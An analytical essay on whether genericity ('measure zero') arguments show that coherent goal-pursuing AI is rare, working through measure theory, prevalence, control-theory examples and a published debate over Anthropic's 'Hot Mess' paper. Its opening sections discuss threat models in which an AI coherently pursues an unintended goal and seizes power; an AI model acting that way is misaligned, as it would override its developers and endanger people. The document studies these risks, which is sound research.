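# What genericity arguments can and cannot show about goal-directed AI

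## The claim that goal-pursuing systems are rare

A genericity argument infers what to expect of a particular system from what is true of almost all possible systems. Physicists use one when they assume that the air in a room will stay spread out, because almost none of the possible arrangements of its molecules crowd them into a corner. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, began making a genericity argument about artificial intelligence in 2023, and several colleagues have since made it too. They argue that systems that consistently pursue one goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so nobody should expect an advanced AI to be one unless its developers work hard to make it one.

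### Dynamical systems, losses and language models

A dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule for how each state changes over time. The definition doesn't require the system to have a purpose. For a swinging pendulum, the state is an angle and a speed, and the rule comes from the laws of mechanics. Other systems have billions of numbers in their state, or a rule that involves chance.

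An optimizer is roughly a system whose behaviour moves the world towards low values of some loss (a number that measures how bad a state is) or high values of some utility (a number that measures how good a state is). If the system chooses actions, its policy is the rule that assigns to each situation an action or the probabilities of different actions.

Losses enter AI first of all through training. A language model contains a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. Developers pick a loss $L(\theta)$, such as how badly the model predicts the next word of existing text, and lower it in small steps by gradient descent:

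$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so subtracting it moves the parameters downhill. The factor $\eta$ scales the step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares the process to a marble sliding down a landscape through something thick enough to stop it from overshooting. In practice, each step uses a random sample of the data, which makes the descent noisy. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

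Training is therefore a dynamical system whose states are parameter settings, and it does descend a loss, at least roughly. Producing text is a different dynamical system. The model takes in a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. In Farid's notation, with $s_n$ for the context after $n$ tokens and $y_{n+1}$ for the new token,

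$$y_{n+1} \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid s_n), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1})$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how much chance enters the draw. The function $\pi_T$ is a policy, with contexts as situations and tokens as actions. The parameters stay fixed throughout, and no loss appears anywhere in the rule. So the fact that training optimizes something leaves it open whether the trained model optimizes anything when it runs. The argument about rarity concerns the running model.

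A running model can be described as a dynamical system in more than one way. Farid takes the whole context as the state, so the state grows with every token and the system never returns to an earlier state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) instead uses a fixed-length window of the internal vectors that the model computes for recent tokens, and each step drops the oldest vector and adds a new one. Both descriptions are legitimate, but they place the same model in different collections of possible systems, which matters when someone makes a claim about "all dynamical systems".

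### Why it matters whether AI pursues goals coherently

Coherence here means that a system's choices are consistent with one fixed set of preferences. Much of the worry about advanced AI involves coherent systems with the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the concern as an AI that pursues, with superhuman competence, a goal its creators didn't intend, and seizes power as a step towards it. To do this, the AI must have the wrong objective and remain a coherent optimizer for a long time. An incoherent AI could still do harm, but the harm would look more like an industrial accident. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

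ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that some experts consider a loss of human control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. It also quotes the report's judgement that goals in conflict with people's intentions make such a loss more likely.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is also sceptical about coherence. He published a long warning about AI in January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). A reader quotes one passage in the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum post about the essay. In that passage, Amodei disputes the "hidden" assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He cites findings by Anthropic's researchers that models are far more psychologically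 complex.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, and critics of Sohl-Dickstein had made a similar complaint in 2023. The critics said they were planning for AI about as coherent as people, which they thought was dangerous enough. People are inconsistent, yet they destroy far more consistent creatures, such as amoebas, without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this. The effective capability that an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises a hundredfold while the fraction falls by half, the agent becomes fifty times as effective. So even a sound argument that advanced AI will be incoherent would not by itself show that it will be safe, though it would change which dangers deserve the most attention.

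### The argument and its premises

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein started from the premise that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Requiring a system to act only in pursuit of one well-defined goal constrains its behaviour very strongly, and this constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more intelligent and thus more complex. This led to the view that a single goal describes an entity's behaviour less well as the entity becomes more intelligent, which Hägele and colleagues call the hot mess theory of intelligence.

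Sohl-Dickstein gave two reasons to doubt that training automatically makes a model coherent by optimizing a fixed objective. First, people use the finished model in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page, for example, has little to do with most of what they ask a chatbot to do. Second, reinforcement learning usually has no fixed objective. Its algorithms learn from stale data, and they often train several interacting models at once, such as an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that scores them. The forces acting on the models therefore usually shift during training instead of pushing steadily toward one goal.

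Sohl-Dickstein thought the same of biological evolution, which in this view lacks even a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs. For example, runaway sexual selection gives peacocks their tails and male fiddler crabs their outsized claws, traits that help an individual against its rivals but lower the fitness of the species as a whole.

The 2026 paper puts the point in mathematical language. Hägele and colleagues consider the space of all dynamical systems and write that the ones which optimize some fixed loss make up a set of "measure zero" within it. Measure zero means, roughly, having no volume: a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, although it contains infinitely many points. It does not mean that such systems cannot exist. As models grow and acquire broader abilities, the paper continues, the space of their possible states and actions expands, and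 this makes the difficulty worse. (A separate consideration in the same passage, that random errors pile up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them, does not depend on rarity at all.)

In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues also write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. They give no derivation, but a simple count shows how this could happen. If $n$ numbers describe the state, and the range of each is divided into ten intervals, there are $10^n$ cells. If the system must move towards the goal from every cell, and could in principle do something different in each, it has to meet a hundred conditions in two dimensions and a million in six. But this count depends heavily on the cells being independent. A short rule such as "move straight towards the target" meets every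 condition at once, in any number of dimensions. How fast the difficulty grows therefore depends on whether training has to fix behaviour cell by cell or can find a rule that covers all the cells.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Among all dynamical systems, those that act as optimizers of a fixed loss have measure zero (rarity).
2. Nobody should expect a particular system to have so rare a property unless someone works to give it that property (effort).
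3. The work required grows as models become more capable, because the space of their states and actions expands (growth).
4. Optimization is no easier to train into a model than other properties are (parity).

Hägele and colleagues state the rarity, growth and parity premises more or less explicitly. They only imply the effort premise, but their argument supports no conclusion about any actual AI without it.

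Together, rarity and effort support only the weak conclusion that making an AI into a coherent optimizer takes work. The strong conclusion, that advanced AI will probably not be a coherent optimizer, also requires that developers' work will fall short. Growth and parity are meant to support that premise. If every gain in capability raises the effort required, then effort that suffices for today's models may not suffice for later ones. If optimization is no easier to produce than anything else, then training a model to be useful will not produce it as a by-product. But whether developers fall short also depends on how much effort companies make and what they aim it at, which no theorem about dynamical systems can establish.

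The published conclusions differ in strength. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein judged that building human-level AI was unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, which is close to the strong version. The theoretical passage of the 2026 paper makes only the weak claim, that AIs should not be expected to act as optimizers "without considerable effort". The blog post is also milder about how the difficulty changes with scale, claiming only that it does not automatically shrink.

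### The exchange over "measure zero"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post of 4 February, RobertM (2026) called the claim a "vacuous attempt at defining away the possibility of building superintelligence". RobertM declined to spend effort on a refutation and instead posted one written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model.

Claude granted that optimizers of a fixed loss have measure zero, but replied that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, do arithmetic, or do anything resembling cognition. By the same argument, we shouldn't expect language models to write coherent text, yet they do. Claude then said the mistake was to picture a developer searching the space of dynamical systems at random and hoping to land on an optimizer. Developers use a highly directed process designed to push systems towards useful, goal-directed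 behaviour, so a uniform distribution over all systems is "the wrong reference class entirely".

RobertM conceded that the weak conclusion "might be trivially true", but objected that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already putting considerable effort into building systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. RobertM considers such systems coherent optimizers. RobertM also rejected parity, arguing that there are reasons to think optimization *is* easier to train in than other properties.

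Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude's answer was correct and was the point. Essentially every interesting property one might want in a dynamical system has measure zero, and achieving it almost always takes hard work. Sohl-Dickstein also drew a distinction that the original passage had not made. AI companies work to reduce how often their models err, but they apply no meaningful pressure on whether a model's remaining errors are the same each time or differ between attempts. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that smarter models will act more like optimizers of the outcomes their developers trained them to achieve, but saw what their failures will look like as an open question.

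That is a considerable retreat from the strong conclusion, at least in its simplest form. If models will increasingly act as optimizers of their training targets, then the rarity of optimizers has not kept models from becoming them. The remaining claim is that imperfect models may learn what to aim at before they learn to pursue it reliably. Another reply on behalf of the paper's authors, beneath RobertM's post, accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The authors also revised the blog post. The version RobertM quoted called language models "dynamical systems, not optimizers", and the revised version calls them "natively" so. The qualification helps because an optimizer is itself a dynamical system, so the two are not alternatives.

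Both sides accept that goal-pursuing systems are rare. They also accept the effort premise if it means only that someone has to do the work, though RobertM thinks it is irrelevant once the work is under way. They mostly failed to engage with each other on growth, since RobertM disputed the experimental evidence about larger models but did not address the theoretical claim about expanding state spaces. They disagree most sharply over parity, but having measure zero supports neither side. Systems that write grammatical English have measure zero, yet developers have built them. Systems that optimize a fixed loss also have measure zero. Because the two sets have the same volume, their rarity in this sense cannot show which is harder to reach by training.

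## Three meanings of "almost all"

A set has measure zero only relative to some measure, a rule that assigns volumes to sets. Hägele and colleagues do not name the measure under which optimizers have no volume. Mathematicians also use "almost all" in at least three senses that sometimes conflict, and two of them conflict even on the number line.

### Small sets of numbers

The usual measure on the line is Lebesgue measure, which gives every interval its length. In the plane it gives area, and so on in higher dimensions. A set of numbers has measure zero if, for every positive $\varepsilon$, some sequence of intervals covers the set and has total length at most $\varepsilon$. The rational numbers, or fractions, have measure zero because we can list them in a sequence and put an interval of length $\varepsilon/2$ around the first, $\varepsilon/4$ around the second and so on, for a total length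 of $\varepsilon$. Every stretch of the line contains infinitely many fractions, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1.

The topological sense of "almost all" depends on which points lie close to which, not on length. A set is dense if every interval contains some of its points. It is open if each of its points has a small interval around it that lies entirely in the set. A set with both properties is large in a fairly robust way, because an arbitrarily small nudge can move any point into it, and a small enough nudge will not move a point back out. A set is residual if it contains all the points shared by some countable sequence of open dense sets, and the complement of a residual set is meagre. For example, removing a single point from the line leaves an open dense set. The fractions are countable, so removing all of them leaves a residual set, the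 irrational numbers. The fractions are therefore meagre.

Residual sets are useful because of a theorem that René Baire proved in 1899. In any complete space (roughly, one with no points missing), every residual set is dense, and therefore not empty. Mathematicians can therefore prove that strange objects of a certain kind exist by showing that they form a residual set.

The fractions are small in both senses. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992), in *Prevalence*, thought that mathematicians had put too much emphasis on examples like this. The two senses are not interchangeable, and the covering argument above already contains a counterexample. The intervals around the fractions together form an open set, which is dense because it contains every fraction. But its total length is at most $\varepsilon$, which could be a millionth.

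### Liouville numbers and circle maps

A Liouville number is one that fractions approximate extraordinarily well. For every whole number $n$, there are integers $p$ and $q \geq 2$ with

$$0 < \left|\lambda - \frac{p}{q}\right| < \frac{1}{q^n}$$

One such number is 0.110001000…, with a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the $k$th 1 gives a fraction whose error is less than $1/q^k$, because such a long run of zeros follows.

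For each $n$, the numbers that satisfy the inequality for some $p$ and $q$ form an open dense set, made up of a small interval around each fraction with the fraction itself removed. The Liouville numbers are the intersection of these sets for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, so they are residual.

To see that they have measure zero, add up the lengths. Between 0 and 1 there are $q+1$ fractions with denominator $q$, each with an interval of length $2/q^n$ around it, so the total is at most

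$$\sum_{q=2}^{\infty} \frac{2(q+1)}{q^n}$$

For $n = 10$ this is about 0.006, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows. The Liouville numbers lie inside all of these sets, so the set they form has length zero. A "typical" real number in the topological sense is a Liouville number, but a number drawn uniformly at random almost never is. The Diophantine numbers, which fractions approximate poorly, are meagre but take up the full length of every interval.

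The same conflict appears in dynamical systems, because systems have parameters and parameters are numbers. Vladimir Arnold studied a family of maps that move a point around a circle:

$$f_{\omega,\varepsilon}(x) = x + \omega + \varepsilon \sin x \pmod{2\pi}$$

Each step turns the point by a fixed angle $\omega$ and adds a push that depends on where the point is. Some of these systems have a stable periodic orbit, a cycle that nearby points settle into. Hunt and colleagues explain that for every $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, the values of $\omega$ that produce a stable cycle form an open dense set, made up of one interval for each rational average rate of rotation. But the total length of those intervals shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, there are values arbitrarily close to every $\omega$ that give a stable cycle, yet a randomly chosen $\omega$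 will very probably not give one. It would therefore be a mistake to read "open and dense" as "likely", although the conflict is milder than with the Liouville numbers because the total length here stays above zero.

Even a single system can have opposite typical behaviors under the two senses. One example is the map that sends each complex number $z$ to $e^z$. For a residual set of starting points, the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane, but for Lebesgue-almost every starting point, it accumulates only at 0, 1, $e$, $e^e$ and so on, the trajectory of 0.

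### Why function spaces have no uniform measure

A genericity argument about AI is meant to help people know what to expect, so a probabilistic sense of "almost all" seems right. Using Lebesgue measure and ignoring topology works for Arnold's maps, where two numbers specify a system, but not for the space of all dynamical systems.

To make the claim definite, we first have to specify which systems are in the space by choosing a set of states and a class of rules. Even a single language model allows more than one choice. Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1 and the rule can be any continuous function. Although this is about as simple as a continuous state space gets, the space of systems has infinitely many dimensions, because no finite list of numbers is enough to specify every such function.

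The next step is to put a measure on that space. Lebesgue measure on the line is uniform in the sense that sliding a set along doesn't change its length. The analogue for functions is a translation-invariant measure, under which adding the same function to every member of a set leaves the set's measure unchanged. Hunt and colleagues give a short proof that no useful measure of this kind exists on an infinite-dimensional separable Banach space. A Banach space is a complete vector space with a notion of size, such as the continuous functions on an interval, where the size of a function is its largest absolute value. It is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to all the others.

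Suppose that a translation-invariant measure gives some open ball of radius $r$ a finite volume. In infinitely many dimensions, that ball has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius $r/4$. The easiest case to picture is the space of infinite sequences with the ordinary Pythagorean distance. Start at the centre of the big ball and go a distance $r/2$ along each coordinate axis in turn. The points reached are about $0.71r$ apart, so balls of radius $r/4$ around them don't touch, and they all fit inside the big ball. (In $n$ dimensions, comparing volumes shows that at most $4^n$ such balls can fit, so the argument never gets going.)

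Because the measure is translation-invariant, all the small balls have the same volume. Infinitely many equal volumes can have a finite sum only if each is zero. Because the space is separable, countably many balls of radius $r/4$ cover it, so it has volume zero too. A translation-invariant measure therefore gives the whole space volume zero if any open ball has finite volume, and otherwise gives every non-empty open set infinite volume.

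Other measures on function spaces do exist, such as Wiener measure, which describes the random path of a particle jostled by molecules and suits some problems well. But under Wiener measure, a set of measure zero can acquire positive measure when the same function is added to all its members. Suppose we drop uniformity and require only that sets of measure zero still have measure zero after such a shift. If the space is also a union of countably many sets of finite measure, the only measure that meets this weaker requirement is zero everywhere. Every usable measure therefore favours some regions over others. A claim that something has "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems" is neither true nor false until someone picks a measure, and whoever picks one has to defend the choice.

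### Probe measures

Hunt and colleagues repaired the notion of "almost every" without finding a uniform measure. They noticed that on the line, and in any finite number of dimensions, there is another way to recognise a set $S$ of Lebesgue measure zero. It is enough to find one probability measure $\mu$, concentrated on a compact set (roughly, one that finitely many small balls can always cover), with

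$$\mu(S + v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } v$$

where $S + v$ is the set $S$ shifted by $v$. This condition makes sense in infinitely many dimensions as well. There, a set that satisfies it is called shy, as is any subset of such a set, and the complement of a shy set is prevalent. (The definition applies directly to Borel sets, which include nearly every set that comes up in practice.) In finitely many dimensions, shy sets are exactly the sets of Lebesgue measure zero.

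A set is shy if adding a random perturbation from one fixed distribution gives a point outside the set with probability 1, whatever the starting point. For example, the continuous functions on $[0,1]$ whose integral is zero form a shy set. If you add a constant $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to any continuous function, its integral rises by $c$. At most one value of $c$ makes the integral zero, and the probability of drawing that value is zero. Hunt and colleagues call the space of constants a probe, meaning a finite-dimensional family of perturbations on which Lebesgue measure can be used to show that the set is shy.

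In an addendum to *Prevalence*, the three mathematicians credited Jens Christensen with an earlier, equivalent definition for separable spaces. According to the survey *Haar null and Haar meager sets* (2016), Christensen introduced these sets in 1972 under the name Haar null sets.

Shyness gives the claim about optimizers a definite meaning in spaces of continuous rules, but it also makes the claim very easy to satisfy. In an infinite-dimensional space, every compact set is shy, and so is every countable union of shy sets. The neural networks with one architecture can be viewed as continuous functions on a bounded range of inputs. The parameter settings of size at most 1 form a compact set, and so do the functions they produce. The same holds for every larger whole-number bound, so the networks with that architecture form a countable union of compact sets, which is shy. There are only countably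 many finite architectures, so the set of all finite neural networks is also shy among the continuous functions. Every subset of a shy set is shy, including both the networks that pursue goals and the networks that don't. A claim meant to distinguish the two needs a smaller space, such as the parameter settings of one architecture.

The definition also requires that any two members of the space can be added, which many dynamical systems don't allow. The sum of two policies is also not a policy, because its probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Hunt and colleagues point out that the theory becomes harder on curved spaces with no natural notion of translation, and their addendum mentions a separate definition by Masato Tsujii for functions between such spaces.

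Prevalence is still a practical notion. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used it in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* to study rules for decisions such as college admissions. They proved that imposing certain popular definitions of fairness "almost always" produces a policy for which there is an alternative that every stakeholder with preferences from a large, natural class would prefer. They stated that "almost always" was meant in the sense of prevalence, so readers can check what they proved.

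Prevalent and residual sets conflict as badly as their finite-dimensional counterparts. One example involves Hausdorff dimension, which measures how thoroughly a set fills space at fine scales and is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled square. The graph of a continuous function has a dimension from 1 to 2. Earlier work had shown that the dimension is 1 for a residual set of functions, and Fraser and Hyde (2011), in *The Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions*, proved that it is 2 for a prevalent set.

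*Haar null sets and the consistent reflection of non-meagreness* (Elekes and Steprāns, 2011) cites an example closer to dynamical systems. A permutation of the integers is a rule that sends each integer to an integer so that every integer is reached exactly once. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a reversible dynamical system. For a residual set of permutations, there are no infinite cycles, so every integer eventually returns to where it started. For almost every permutation in Christensen's sense, which also extends to permutations, there are only finitely many finite cycles, so all but finitely many integers never return. Whether typical reversible systems return to their starting point therefore depends on which of these two meanings of "typical" is used.

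### Coordinates and computers

If we consider only one architecture with $n$ parameters, we can use Lebesgue measure again. The total volume of $n$-dimensional space is infinite, so we must confine each parameter to a bounded range to turn this measure into a probability. The resulting probabilities still depend on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and let $y = x^2$. Then $y$ is below $1/4$ exactly when $x$ is below $1/2$, which happens half the time. If $y$ were uniform, it would be below $1/4$ only a quarter of the time. So a quantity and its square cannot both be uniform, and often nothing in the problem makes one of them the natural choice. For example, an engineer could describe the noise in a system by its standard deviation or by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. If one engineer tries to be neutral by assuming the standard deviation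 is uniform, and another does so by assuming the variance is uniform, they will disagree about how common quiet systems are.

The disagreement grows with the number of dimensions. The chance that $y$ is below 0.01 is one in ten if $x$ is uniform and one in a hundred if $y$ is uniform. For a thousand independent quantities of this kind, the chance that all of them are below 0.01 is $10^{-1000}$ under the first assumption and $10^{-2000}$ under the second.

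Hunt and colleagues note that a set with Lebesgue measure zero still has measure zero after any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. If the parameters really are continuous, "measure zero" is therefore a more robust claim than "a tiny fraction", which can depend on the choice of coordinates.

On a digital computer, a model with $N$ parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16N}$ possible settings. This number is enormous but finite, so if every setting counts equally, only the empty set has measure zero. The topological notions also become trivial, because the only residual set in a finite discrete space is the whole space. Arguments about software therefore have to replace "measure zero" with "a very small fraction", and the size of that fraction matters.

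Such fractions are sometimes easy to calculate. A deterministic rule on $K$ states sends each state to one of $K$ possible successors, so there are $K^K$ rules, of which $K!$ are reversible. The reversible fraction is about 0.036% for ten states and about $10^{-42}$ for a hundred. These numbers depend on $K$ and on the decision to count every rule equally, which is the finite version of choosing coordinates. Storing numbers on a computer involves a similar decision. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, values range from about −65,000 to 65,000, but nearly half of them lie between −1 and 1, so a distribution that is uniform over the stored bit patterns is far from uniform over the numbers they represent.

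### Functions without slopes

Claims about "almost all" objects can cause trouble even when the different notions agree and the intended one is stated. In one well-known case, a residual set is also prevalent, but its members are not the objects people usually encounter.

A continuous function is nowhere differentiable if its graph has no slope at any point. Kesavan, in *Continuous functions that are nowhere differentiable*, quotes an 1893 letter in which Charles Hermite calls such functions a "lamentable plague". Stefan Banach later showed that they are residual among the continuous functions, so the functions that have a slope at even one point are the exceptions.

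Hunt (1994), in *The Prevalence of Continuous Nowhere Differentiable Functions*, proved that they are also prevalent. A probe with one dimension can't establish this. Whatever continuous function $g$ one tries as the perturbation, the function $f(x) = -x\,g(x)$ defeats it, because

$$f(x) + \lambda g(x) = (\lambda - x)\,g(x)$$

and this has a slope at $x = \lambda$, namely $-g(\lambda)$, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The random perturbation never gets rid of the slope; it only moves it. The proof therefore uses two functions, $g$ and $h$, chosen so that every combination $\lambda g + \mu h$ is itself nowhere differentiable unless both coefficients are zero.

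Under the ordinary definition of slope, almost every continuous function has no slope at any point, in both senses of "almost every". The two senses disagree if a vertical tangent counts as an infinite slope. The functions with a slope somewhere are then still meagre, but Elekes and Steprāns report that they are no longer shy.

Most functions that scientists use are nevertheless smooth. Physicists use polynomials, exponentials and sines, and solve equations whose solutions are differentiable by construction. Machine-learning engineers build networks from pieces that are differentiable almost everywhere, because gradient descent requires derivatives. Nowhere differentiable functions do appear in science where many small independent shocks accumulate, as in the path of a pollen grain in water. Physicists model that path with Wiener measure, under which a path is nowhere differentiable with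 probability 1.

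## How the definition of an optimizer decides whether optimizers are rare

Whether optimizers are rare depends on the definition of an optimizer as well as on the measure. When Hägele and colleagues write of systems that "act as optimizers of a fixed loss", the phrase has a strict reading and a more forgiving one, and other writers use "optimizer" more loosely still. Four definitions matter here:

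- An exact optimizer of a fixed loss does as well as possible on a loss that someone named in advance.
- A near-optimizer of a fixed loss comes within a stated margin of the best possible.
- An optimizer of some loss does as well as possible on at least one loss, which an observer may pick after watching the system.
- A system with a robust target state moves towards a small set of states from many starting points, and keeps doing so after a disturbance.

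A small problem from control engineering gives a different answer for each of them.

### A controller with one adjustable number

Imagine a chemical reactor that should stay at a set temperature, and let $x$ be the error in degrees. The reaction feeds on its own heat, so an error left alone grows. A controller counters it with heating or cooling $u$:

$$x' = x + u$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The controller follows the rule $u = -kx$, and the number $k$, called the gain, sets how hard it pushes back. Substituting the rule gives $x' = (1-k)x$, so the error dies away if $k$ is above 1 and persists or grows otherwise.

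The engineer wants small errors and little effort, and therefore chooses the loss

$$J = \int_0^\infty (3x^2 + u^2)\,dt$$

To find the best controller, note that $3x^2 + u^2$ equals $(u+3x)^2$ minus the rate of change of $3x^2$. For any control that brings the error to zero, integrating gives

$$J = 3x(0)^2 + \int_0^\infty (u+3x)^2\,dt$$

The first term depends only on the starting error. The second term is zero only if $u = -3x$ at all times, so a gain of 3 beats every other control, linear or not. The possible gains form a line, and the exact optimizer is a single point on that line, so the set of exact optimizers has measure zero.

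With any other gain above 1, the loss is

$$J = \left(3 + \frac{(k-3)^2}{2(k-1)}\right)x(0)^2$$

The penalty grows with the square of the distance from 3, so small errors add very little to it. Every gain from about 2.68 to 3.38 gives a loss within 1% of the best possible. If the engineer drew a gain uniformly between 0 and 10, it would have about a 7% chance of falling in that interval. Tightening the margin to 0.01% makes the interval ten times narrower, but its width stays above zero for any positive margin.

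Near-optimizers can still be very rare. For ten reactors, each with its own randomly drawn gain, the chance that all ten come within 1% of their best loss is about three in a trillion. But this probability depends on the margin, the range of gains and the number of reactors, and the phrase "measure zero" leaves out all three. It also matters which definition each side of the argument uses. Under the strict definition, a controller with a gain of 2.99 is not an optimizer, even though nobody using the reactor could distinguish it from one. The systems that worry RobertM in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* need to be near-optimizers at most.

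If the observer can choose any loss of the form $qx^2 + u^2$, the same algebra gives a best gain of $1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, so a gain $k$ is optimal when $q = k(k-2)$. This makes $q$ zero or positive for every gain of 2 or more. (At exactly 2, the loss counts only effort, and the gain is best only among controls that bring the error to zero, since doing nothing would give zero loss.) Gains between 1 and 2 also remove the error, but they would need a negative $q$, and so a loss that rewards errors. On the range from 0 to 10, 80% of gains are optimal for some loss of this form, and 90% return the reactor to its target after any disturbance.

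### Kalman's question

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal. He found that not every stabilizing rule minimizes a meaningful loss, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) recounts. For linear systems, a meaningful loss is the sum of a positive quadratic term in the state and a positive quadratic term in the control. The gains between 1 and 2 are simple examples of stabilizing rules that minimize no such loss.

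Permitting slightly more losses reverses the answer. Suppose the engineer penalizes fast temperature changes instead of effort, with the loss $\int (x'^2 + c^2x^2)\,dt$. The best response is $x' = -cx$, which is a gain of $1 + c$, so every gain above 1 is now optimal for some loss. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) contains a similar general result for systems that move in discrete steps, where any stabilizing linear rule minimizes some positive-definite quadratic loss in the state and control together. If the loss may also be zero away from the target, the rule doesn't have to be stabilizing. The loss $\int (u+kx)^2\,dt$ is zero for the gain $k$, so every gain is optimal for some loss, including gains under which the reactor explodes.

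Engineers use this freedom deliberately. Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, start with a standard stabilizing rule for a nonlinear system and let the engineer choose the penalty for each amount of control effort. A formula then turns the standard rule into a stronger one that uniquely minimizes a total loss containing that penalty, and the rest of the loss follows from the controller. If the penalty is quadratic, the formula doubles the control. This works in the reactor example because doubling any gain above 1 gives a gain above 2, which is optimal for some $q$. In general, the formula also has to supply a weight on effort that varies from state to state so that the new rule is optimal.

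Kalman's condition is much harder to meet in higher dimensions. Kalman showed that the gain matrix of an optimal rule must equal the transpose of the matrix through which the controls act, multiplied by a symmetric matrix. If there are $n$ errors and each has its own control, the gain matrix itself must be symmetric. This rules out nothing for one reactor, because a $1 \times 1$ matrix is always symmetric. For two or more reactors, symmetric matrices have measure zero among all gain matrices, so the optimal rules do too, even though the observer may still choose the cost on the state.

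### Steepest descent in many dimensions

The same symmetry appears without any controller. Let the state be a list of $n$ numbers, and let a vector field $v$ specify how the state moves, so that $x' = v(x)$. The strictest way to descend a loss $L$ is steepest descent, $v = -\nabla L$. In one dimension every continuous field does this for some loss, namely minus its own integral. In two or more dimensions a smooth field can do it only if

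$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{for every pair } i, j$$

because both sides are second derivatives of the same function. A field that carries states around in circles violates this condition. It cannot be steepest descent on anything, since no function can keep falling all the way around a loop and return to its starting value.

Sums, multiples and limits of gradient fields are also gradient fields, so the gradient fields form a closed subspace of the smooth fields on, say, a ball. This subspace is shy. If adding $c$ times a rotation to some field gave a gradient field for two different values of $c$, the difference between the two results would also be a gradient field. But that difference is a nonzero multiple of the rotation, which is not a gradient field. So at most one value of $c$ works, and a randomly drawn $c$ has probability zero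 of being that value. The subspace is also meagre, because a closed subspace smaller than the whole space contains no nonempty open set. Under this definition, the rarity premise is true in both the measure-based and the topological sense, even if the observer may choose the loss afterwards.

For a linear system $x' = Ax$, the condition is that the matrix $A$ is symmetric, which requires $n(n-1)/2$ equations, or 1 in two dimensions, 45 in ten and 499,500 in a thousand. This number grows quadratically, much more slowly than the exponential growth in the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, because a linear rule does not let the system behave independently in each part of its state space.

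Whether a system follows steepest descent also depends on the choice of units. Measuring one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the off-diagonal entries in that coordinate's row of the system's matrix by 100 and divides those in its column by 100. If the matrix was symmetric and any of those entries were nonzero, it is no longer symmetric, though the physical system is the same. A property that changes with the units cannot justify hopes or fears about AI.

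### Random systems that approach a target

Monotonic progress is a weaker demand than steepest descent. The distance to the target must fall at every moment, but the system may take any route. For a linear system with its target at the origin,

$$\frac{d}{dt}|x|^2 = 2\,x^{T} S x, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{T})$$

so progress is monotonic exactly when all the eigenvalues of the symmetric part $S$ are negative. Stability is weaker again, requiring only that the system gets to the target in the long run. The system $x' = -x + 10y$, $y' = -y$ is stable, but if it starts at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, it first moves to more than three times its original distance. (Here too the units matter. Measured in units a tenth as large, $y$ becomes $10y$, and progress is monotonic.)

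In two dimensions we can work out exactly how common each property is. Draw the four entries of $A$ independently from a standard normal distribution and write

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} t+d & b-r \\ b+r & t-d \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers $t$, $d$, $b$ and $r$ are then independent and normal with equal variances. The number $r$ is the strength of the rotation, and steepest descent requires it to be exactly zero. Stability requires $t < 0$ and $t^2 + r^2 > d^2 + b^2$. By symmetry each condition holds half the time, and the two are independent, so a quarter of the systems are stable. Monotonic progress requires $-t > \sqrt{d^2+b^2}$, which holds when the point $(t, d, b)$ lies within 45 degrees of the negative $t$ axis, as seen from the origin. All directions are equally likely, so the probability is the fraction of the sphere within that cone, $(1-\cos 45°)/2$, or about 0.146.

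The loosest definition requires only that the system lower some quadratic function whenever it is away from the origin. Every linear system meets this definition unless one of its eigenvalues has a real part of exactly zero, which has probability zero. Even $x' = x$, which grows without bound from any nonzero starting point, qualifies because it keeps lowering $-x^2$.

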